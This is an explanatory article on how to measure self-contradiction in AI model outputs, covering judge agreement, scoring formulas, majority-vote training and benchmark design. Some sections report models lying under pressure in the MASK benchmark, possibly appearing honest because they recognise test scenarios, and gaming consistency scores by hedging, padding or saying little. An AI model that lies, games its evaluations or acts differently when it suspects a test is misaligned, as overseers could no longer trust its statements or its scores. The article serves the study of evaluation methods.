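If two judges report different contradictions in the same text, at least one is wrong or they define contradiction differently. In *RubricAtlas*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6 Luna, judge 989 financial research reports, and measured the models' agreement with Cohen's kappa. Kappa corrects for chance with the same formula as Mancoridis and Hitzig's score, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

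Kappa was 0.71 on whether a report contained a specific piece of analysis, such as a comparison with named competitors, but the median kappa on ten rules about flawed arguments was 0.16.

Two of these rules are close to tests for contradictions. One requires a report to use objects, metrics and baselines consistently. The two judges gave the same verdict on it about 71% of the time, but they would have agreed about 64% of the time by chance, so kappa was 0.22. The other rule covers how a report deals with important conflicts and uncertainties. The judges agreed on it about 91% of the time, mostly on cases that neither flagged, and kappa was 0.06. DeepSeek flagged 706 cases and GPT-6 Luna flagged 193, but only 41 cases were flagged by both.

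Wang and colleagues suggest that the rules leave too much for the judges to decide, such as when a claim is "overstated", while the checks for specific content state exact conditions. The judges also ran with different amounts of reasoning when applying the rules, so the wording alone doesn't explain their disagreement.

The first author checked 300 of the decisions about specific content without seeing the models' answers. This sample deliberately included many cases where the models disagreed. Agreement between the author and the models, measured by kappa, was 0.49 for DeepSeek and 0.43 for GPT-6 Luna. The author did not check the decisions about flawed arguments, so it is unclear which model was more often right about those.

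*A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (2024) tested whether GPT-4-Turbo could tell when two assessments of a statement contradicted each other. The model agreed with human labels 67% to 68% of the time. Agreement was almost the same whether it gave a score, answered yes or no, or had the option of "unsure". The researchers had already removed cases that people found uncertain or open to interpretation, so agreement on the full set might have been lower.

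### Judges from the same model family

A judge might overlook contradictions written by a model from its own family if both tend to make the same errors, and this could change a ranking. Suppose one model makes 10 contradictions per 10,000 words and another makes 8. If the judge detects only 50% of the first model's contradictions, because that model is from its own family, and 80% of the second's, it will count 5 and 6.4, and the worse model will appear more consistent.

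*RankJudge* offers some evidence to the contrary. When GPT-5.5 wrote the test conversations, it ranked second as a judge and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked eleventh. When Opus 4.7 wrote them, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus rose to third, while the order of the other 19 judges hardly changed. Each model was therefore better at judging conversations it had generated.

This doesn't rule out a blind spot for accidental contradictions. In *RankJudge*, the generating model inserts a flaw deliberately, and may later detect it because it is typical of the flaws that model inserts. The model failed to avoid an accidental contradiction while writing, so a judge based on the same model could well miss it too. To test for this, researchers could have judges from several model families check the same ordinary outputs, ask people to confirm the contradictions, and compare each judge's recall across the models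 that wrote the outputs.

### What a benchmark should publish about its detector

A benchmark should report its detector's precision on the outputs it scores, since precision on a balanced test set can be much higher. This only requires people to review a random sample of the contradictions the detector reports. If 150 out of 200 are real, the estimated precision is 75%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points.

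Recall takes more work to measure, because someone has to read a sample of ordinary outputs in full, including the passages the detector didn't flag. If there is one contradiction per 5,000 words, a sample with 40 contradictions contains 200,000 words, which take about 13 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

Readers miss contradictions too. Li, Raheja and Kumar cite psychological research showing that people struggle to notice them in unfamiliar, informative texts, particularly when the conflicting statements are far apart. If two people read the sample independently, we can estimate how many contradictions they both missed. Suppose the first reader finds 30 and the second finds 24, including 18 of the first reader's 30, or 60%. If the second reader's 24 are also 60% of the total, the sample contains 40 contradictions, four of which neither reader found. The true number is probably higher,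 because both readers are likely to miss the subtle ones.

Together, the two readers found 36 different contradictions. If the detector reports 24 of those, its recall is about 67%, with a margin of error of about 15 points. That is precise enough to identify a poor detector but not to distinguish between two similar ones.

The benchmark should also report how often people agree with each other and with the detector about whether a flagged passage is a contradiction. It should publish the underlying counts as well as a percentage or kappa, so that agreement on the many compatible passages doesn't hide disagreement on the few contradictions. Separate figures for each model would show whether the detector misses more of one model's contradictions than another's.

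## What should a consistency score count, and what does a high one show?

Even a perfect detector would only list conflicts. A tester would still have to turn that list into a score, and different formulas can rank the same two texts in opposite orders.

### Six ways to count

Suppose report A makes 10 claims, two of which contradict each other. Report B makes 40 claims, six of which form three contradictory pairs.

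| What the score counts | Report A | Report B | Better report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Fail | Fail | Tie |
| Total conflicts | 1 | 3 | A |
| Claims involved in a conflict | 2 | 6 | A |
| Conflicts as a share of all pairs | 1/45 = 2.2% | 3/780 = 0.4% | B |
| Conflicts per 10 claims | 1 | 0.75 | B |
| Largest consistent share | 90% | 92.5% | B |

The largest consistent share is the size of the largest set of claims that could all be true together, divided by the total number of claims. To become consistent, report A has to lose one claim and report B has to lose three, which leaves 9 of 10 and 37 of 40. *Exploiting Uncertainty for Querying Inconsistent Description Logics Knowledge Bases* (2023) calls a measure "relative" if it accounts for the size of the collection and "absolute" if it doesn't. Report A does better on the absolute counts in the table, and report B on the relative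 ones.

A pass-or-fail score suits documents in which a single contradiction can do serious harm, such as a contract or a dosing schedule. It compares long texts poorly because nearly all of them fail. If each group of ten claims has an independent 20% chance of containing a conflict, only about 11% of reports with 100 claims will pass.

The total number of conflicts shows an editor how much there is to fix. It is also a fair way to compare models that fill in the same form. With free text, it favours short answers, since adding claims can create conflicts but never removes any.

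A tester needs the share of contradictory pairs to predict a detector's precision, but this measure makes long texts look more consistent. A report with 20 claims and two conflicts has the same number of conflicts per claim as report A, yet only 1.1% of its pairs conflict, about half of report A's share. Conflicts per 10 claims is better for comparing texts of different lengths. It is similar to errors per 10,000 words, except that wordy sentences don't improve the score.

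The largest share of claims that can all be true together is a suitable score for a system that has to delete claims until the rest agree. It is also an upper limit on factual precision, so at most 90% of the claims in report A and 92.5% of those in report B can be true.

### When conflicts overlap

Counting is harder when one claim takes part in several conflicts. Livshits, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Properties of Inconsistency Measures for Databases*, studied this problem for records that must obey fixed rules. One of their examples lists five American airports, four of them in Key West. The rules require airports in the same town to have the same country and continent, and airports in the same country to have the same continent. They changed four entries so that the country is sometimes "US" and sometimes "USA", and the continent is sometimes "NAm" and sometimes "Am". These changes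 produce seven conflicting pairs involving all five records, but deleting three records is enough to resolve them.

Livshits and colleagues propose four properties for a good measure:

- **Positivity:** it is above zero if and only if there is an inconsistency.
- **Monotonicity:** stricter rules never lower it.
- **Continuity:** a single repair has only a limited relative effect.
- **Progression:** as long as any inconsistency remains, some single repair lowers it.

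A pass-or-fail score lacks progression, because it doesn't change until someone resolves the last conflict. The number of conflicts lacks continuity, because a single correction can change it sharply. If one wrong date clashes with 20 other claims, correcting that date removes all 20 conflicts.

The smallest number of claims that must be deleted to restore consistency has all four properties. For the wrong date, this number is 1, which matches the number of mistakes. Dividing it by the total number of claims and subtracting the result from 1 gives the largest consistent share, which is therefore a good default measure for texts whose conflicts overlap.

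Finding the smallest number of deletions is computationally hard for large databases, so Livshits and colleagues suggest an approximation that allows partial deletions. The deleted parts of the claims in each conflict must add up to at least one whole claim. If each of three claims contradicts the other two, a tester has to delete two claims, but the approximation can delete half of each, for a total of 1.5. A report with a few dozen claims and a handful of conflicts rarely needs this approximation.

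A measure can also account for the size of each conflict. *Inconsistency Measures for Relational Databases* (2019) describes one that gives larger minimal inconsistent subsets a smaller weight, and *Towards Large-scale Inconsistency Measurement* (2015) explains that a conflict is more obvious when it needs fewer statements. If the weight is 1 divided by the number of claims in the conflict, a contradictory pair counts as 1/2 and the conflict in the Norvane profile as 1/3. This weighting makes sense for a score that reflects what readers will notice, but less sense for a test of reasoning, because larger conflicts may be more informative there and every conflict contains at least one false claim, whatever its size.

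Some scores depend on which other models the tester includes. *BEHONEST* (Chern, Hu and colleagues, 2024) treats consistency as one of three aspects of honesty. It combines four consistency tests into an overall score after rescaling each one so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 100. Suppose three models agree with their own answers 80%, 90% and 95% of the time. Their rescaled scores are 0, 67 and 100. If a fourth model with 40% joins the comparison, the first three score 73, 91 and 100, even though their answers haven't changed. Such scores can rank the models in one study but can't show progress from one year to the next.

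### Scoring well without merit

The easiest way to avoid contradictions is to say little. A report with one claim gets a perfect score on all six measures. To prevent this, a tester can list the facts an answer must contain and report how many it includes.

Repeating claims improves the relative measures. If report A restated each of its eight sound claims once, it would have 18 claims and 0.56 conflicts per 10 claims, and its largest consistent share would rise from 90% to 94%. The tester should therefore count only distinct claims and leave out any that merely follow from others. Otherwise, a model could pad its answer by adding that a company with 140 employees has more than 100 employees, and more than 50.

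Hedging is harder to deal with. If the Norvane profile stated only that Hallam founded the company "some years ago" as "a fairly young woman", no plausible birth year could contradict it. A tester can require exact values for facts that have them, but this doesn't help with open questions. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a study from a research fellowship run by Anthropic, tried a more general test for vague writing, measuring whether a response helped a second model predict related outside information, such as web search results. The test failed. Predictor models tended to disagree about which responses were useful, and the scores did not correlate with the models' ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote on which of two responses they prefer.

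A model can also be consistently wrong, as in the version of the Norvane profile that gives Hallam's birth year as 1985. Only a separate truth score can detect this, and the tester should not average the two scores. A model with 100% for consistency and 50% for truth would have the same average as one with 80% and 70%, although the first only needs to be more accurate and the second also needs to be more consistent.

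A consistency score can also reward a model for keeping wrong answers. In one test by Chern and colleagues, a model answers a multiple-choice question, and the user then asks whether it is sure and suggests a randomly chosen wrong answer. The model counts as consistent if it keeps its first choice, so a model that never changes its answer would get a perfect score, even on questions it got wrong the first time. The tester could suggest the right answer in some cases and check whether the model accepts it.

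### Does rewarding consistency make models more accurate?

Choosing the most common of several answers often improves accuracy, but it increases errors on some questions. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model gives the right one 60% of the time. A majority vote over 15 independent samples will be right 79% of the time. If the model gives the right answer only 40% of the time, the vote will be right 21% of the time.

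Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a training method from 2025, turns this vote into a reward. The model samples several answers to each problem, and training reinforces those that agree with the majority. TTRL needs no answer key, but as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out, a consensus offers "no independent guarantee of correctness".

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) compares such training with true labels, with majority-vote labels, and with majority-vote labels after the wrong ones are removed. With all the majority-vote labels, performance improved at first and then fell sharply. The labels were becoming less accurate before the fall, because the model was learning from its own mistakes and repeating them more often in later votes. Removing the wrong labels kept performance stable, which is good evidence that they caused the collapse. But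 removing them requires an answer key, so this fix doesn't work for tasks without one.

More varied sampling doesn't solve the problem either. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) reports that a higher sampling temperature changes how fast a model settles on its initial majority answer, but not whether it does. It also proves that exploration that treats all answers alike preserves the order of their probabilities. If a wrong answer starts at 50% and the right one at 30%, the wrong one stays ahead. Compared with TTRL alone, adding a bonus for rare answers made the model more likely to produce at least one correct answer in 32 attempts but lowered its accuracy on a single attempt.

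*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines when majority votes can replace an answer key. It looks at whether the reward errors across a whole batch of problems have a shared component. If they don't, errors on different problems should partly cancel out, so training could still move in roughly the right direction despite many wrong votes. This is less likely when a model has a systematic misconception, because its errors would tend to point the same way.

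Other researchers prevent the model from raising its reward by changing the target. *Learning via Self-Consistency for Diffusion-based Video Reasoning* (2026) warns that a model rewarded for agreeing with itself can learn to give the same useless output every time, such as an empty mask when the task is to mark an object in a video. The paper's remedy is to compute the consensus before the reward-based stage of training and keep it fixed. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) takes the reward from a model of a different family. A fixed consensus can still be wrong, and two model families can share a misconception.

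Majority-vote rewards depend on agreement between runs. The evidence on whether consistency between different claims improves accuracy is more mixed. Solvers that reconciled a model's answers raised accuracy in BeliefBank and ConCoRD, but making GPT-4o-mini's forecasts more coherent did not reliably make them more accurate.

*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* tested consistency across questions as a training signal. It measured consistency by how well a fixed judge model could predict a model's response to one question from that model's responses to others. Across models, this measure correlated strongly with LMArena ratings, although those ratings reflect preferences and not only accuracy. Training for consistency on difficult conceptual questions improved the ability to clear up conceptual confusion. It did not improve forecasting accuracy, and neither did training on any of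 the other indirect signals. Training directly on forecasting accuracy also made forecasts more consistent.

One would expect that asymmetry. True answers have to agree with each other, so a model that learns the truth becomes more consistent. But a model can also pick any founding year and any plausible birth year for Hallam, then make the profile consistent by adjusting her age. There are hundreds of such combinations, and at most one is right.

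### Comparing statements with beliefs

A model may also contradict itself because it is lying. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, test for this by comparing what a model states under pressure with what it states when it has no reason to lie. The benchmark has 1,500 examples, of which 500 are private. Each one concerns a single proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, and the test works as follows:

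1. A "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to state something false, for instance by asking it to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods.
2. In separate prompts, the tester asks about the proposition neutrally three times. For yes-or-no propositions, she also asks two indirect questions.
3. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. If they don't, the model has "no belief" on the matter.
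4. An LLM judge works out which value each response gives to the proposition, and a program compares the values.

A model lies if its statement under pressure differs from its belief, and it is inaccurate if its belief differs from the truth. A model that sincerely believes a falsehood and repeats it under pressure is therefore honest but inaccurate. The researchers checked the judge by labelling 150 examples by hand, and its final verdicts matched their labels in 86.4% of cases.

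The main honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies, so evasive answers and missing beliefs count in the model's favour. The last column of this table instead gives honest answers as a share of honest answers and lies combined, calculated from the published results:

| Model | Honest | Lies | Accuracy | Main honesty score | Honest share of clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 82.2% | 73.4% | 64% |
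| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 78.6% | 55.5% | 33% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 72.5% | 37.0% | 18% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 23.0% | 86.9% | 51% |

Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, has the best main score of the four models because 73% of its results were neither honest answers nor lies. Among the clear cases, it lied about as often as it was honest. A model can similarly avoid contradictions by saying little.

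A reader raised this objection on the forum post that announced *The MASK Benchmark*. The research team replied by pointing to a version of the score in the paper's appendix that leaves out examples without a belief but keeps evasions. The choice of score affects one of the paper's main results. Models trained with more computing power tended to be less honest under the original score (a correlation of −0.60), and the correlation was weaker but still negative under the appendix version. *The MASK Benchmark* concludes only that honesty does not improve with scale.

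Later results vary widely. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives honesty scores of around 45% for the model it describes and 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. *Smarter Models Lie Less*, a forum post, cites a non-lying rate of 95% for a version of Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning and suggests that MASK is nearly saturated. It finds that more capable models now tend to lie less, but says they may only appear honest because they recognise the scenarios as fictional.

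MASK judges one proposition per example, so it can miss other lies. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) found that models often lied about something else in the same response or deceived in another way. When a language model judged whole responses, it frequently found lies in ones that MASK had labelled honest. A model that gave the same deliberate falsehood in its neutral answers would also pass, because the falsehood would be recorded as its belief.

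Training can improve honesty on tests of this kind. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) used MASK as one of five settings in which models lie. They trained the models, on data unrelated to the five settings, to answer honestly when a prompt encourages deception. This raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and adding prompts that encourage honesty raised it to 65%. A model can make these gains without learning new facts, since it only has to state what it already believes.

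### The author who expects a mistake

A careful writer can have good reasons for beliefs that cannot all be true. For example, a historian may believe every claim in her book but admit in the preface that the book probably contains an error. If she believes that it does contain one, her beliefs are jointly inconsistent, because either one of the claims is false or her belief that there is an error is false. The philosopher D. C. Makinson described this "preface paradox" in 1965.

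The admission is still reasonable. If a text has 50 independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the probability that all of them are true is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so the author should be about 92% confident that at least one is false. This result depends on the claims being independent. If they all came from one source that is either entirely right or entirely wrong, the probability that all are true would be 95%.

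The paradox depends on agglomeration, the principle that if it is rational to believe *p* and rational to believe *q*, it is rational to believe both together. Many philosophers respond by rejecting this principle, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*. Henry Kyburg had already rejected it because of a similar puzzle about lotteries. In a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, each ticket is 99% likely to lose, but they cannot all lose.

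An obvious objection is that this would excuse any contradiction. The encyclopedia suggests that Kyburg could reply by appealing to a "scale effect", where inconsistency is tolerable when spread over a large set of statements but less so as the set gets smaller. *Towards Large-scale Inconsistency Measurement* includes a measure that makes this precise. It is the largest number p for which every statement in the set can have a probability of at least p. For two claims that contradict each other, this is 1/2. For the three conflicting claims in the Norvane profile, it is 2/3, and for 50 claims plus an admission that one of them is false, it is 50/51, or about 98%.

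An author can therefore be highly confident of every claim in a book and still expect an error. But a model cannot coherently be 95% sure of each of the three Norvane claims, because those probabilities add up to 2.85 and their sum can be at most 2.

A benchmark should not count a general admission of error as a contradiction. If it did, a pass-or-fail score would fail any text that included one, and a model could improve its score by leaving the warning out. But the warning shouldn't excuse a specific conflict either. The benchmark should still count the conflict between Hallam's dates, even if a note says "this profile may contain errors".

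When a model states its confidence in its claims, the tester can check whether the probabilities fit together, as with forecasts. If "probably" means more than 50% likely, two incompatible claims still conflict when the model calls each "probably" true. Three "probably" claims about Hallam's birth year, the founding year and her age need not conflict even if they can't all be true, since each could be 60% likely. Claims with "may" almost never conflict. For example, a model can consistently say that she may have been born in 1979 and that she may have been born in 1985.

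Openly uncertain claims should therefore get a smaller consistency penalty or none, but this rewards hedging. The truth score can offset this if it accounts for confidence. The Brier score, for example, gives a true claim a penalty of 0.16 at 60% confidence and 0.0025 at 95%. If the claim is false, the penalties are 0.36 and 0.90. A model minimizes its expected Brier penalty by stating its actual confidence.

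### Requirements for a sound benchmark

A sample test item can show how these points fit together. Suppose a ferry company called Calder Ferries has public records that a tester can consult. (The company is invented here, but a real item would use a real one.) The model has to write a 500-word profile of the company as it was at the end of 2025, including 13 exact facts in four groups:

| Group | Required facts | How they must fit together |
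|---|---|---|
| Founder | Birth year, founding year, age at founding | The age is the difference between the years, or one less |
| Fleet | Number of boats, seats per boat, total seats | The first two multiply to give the third |
| Staff | Employees at each of three depots, total employees | The depots add up to the total |
| Timetable | First weekday departure, crossing time, arrival | The departure plus the crossing time gives the arrival |

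All the boats have the same number of seats, and all the employees work at one of the depots. The item then meets eight requirements:

| Requirement | Reason | In this item |
|---|---|---|
| A stated scope | Otherwise it is unclear which claims have to agree | All the claims in one profile |
| Interlocking claims | Unrelated claims can't conflict, so a pass would mean little | Four groups of linked facts |
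| Claims kept in context | Lost dates or names can create conflicts or hide them | Staff figures for the end of 2025, and a weekday timetable |
| Conflicts of known size and distance | Detectors miss more conflicts that are large or spread out | Three groups of three facts and one of four, with the founding year in the first paragraph and the founder's age in the last |
| A minimum of content | Short or vague answers avoid contradictions | 13 exact facts |
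| A separate truth score | False claims can be consistent | A comparison with the company's records |
| A validated detector | Missed conflicts and false alarms distort the score | A model extracts the 13 values, a program does the arithmetic, and people check a sample |
| Fresh items | Models may have seen published answers in training | New companies in each edition, with some items kept private |

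The program's role follows MASK, which found that asking an LLM judge directly whether a statement matched a belief was unreliable. Here too, the language model only has to find the values. This method misses contradictions outside the 13 facts, such as a founder who is afraid of water in one paragraph and a keen sailor in another, so a general detector is still needed to find them.

Private items matter most when developers want to do well on a benchmark. Scale AI, the data company that helped create MASK, uses the 500 private examples for its public ranking. It places one model above another only if their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. Ranking models this way with the Calder item would require many companies. If a model keeps 75% of staff groups consistent, the margin of error is about eight percentage points with 100 companies and about four with 500.

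Suppose one model states all 13 facts. It lists 20, 30 and 25 employees at the three depots but gives a total of 85. It also gives the first ferry a 7:10 departure, a 45-minute crossing and a 7:55 arrival, but the records show a 35-minute crossing. Everything else is right. A second model writes that a woman in her thirties founded the company in the late 1990s and that it has a small fleet. It gives exact figures only for the staff at each of the three depots and the time of the first departure, and all four are correct.

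| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Required facts stated | 13 of 13 | 4 of 13 |
| Groups with all their facts | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Complete groups that are consistent | 3 of 4 | None to check |
| Stated facts that are true | 10 of 13 | 4 of 4 |

The first model has one conflict among four claims, which comparing the claims in pairs would miss. Its timetable is consistent but wrong, and only the comparison with the records shows the error. The second model has no conflicts and no errors, so it would rank higher if the tester measured only consistency and factual precision. But it gave too few facts in each group to contradict itself, so the tester should record its consistency as untested.
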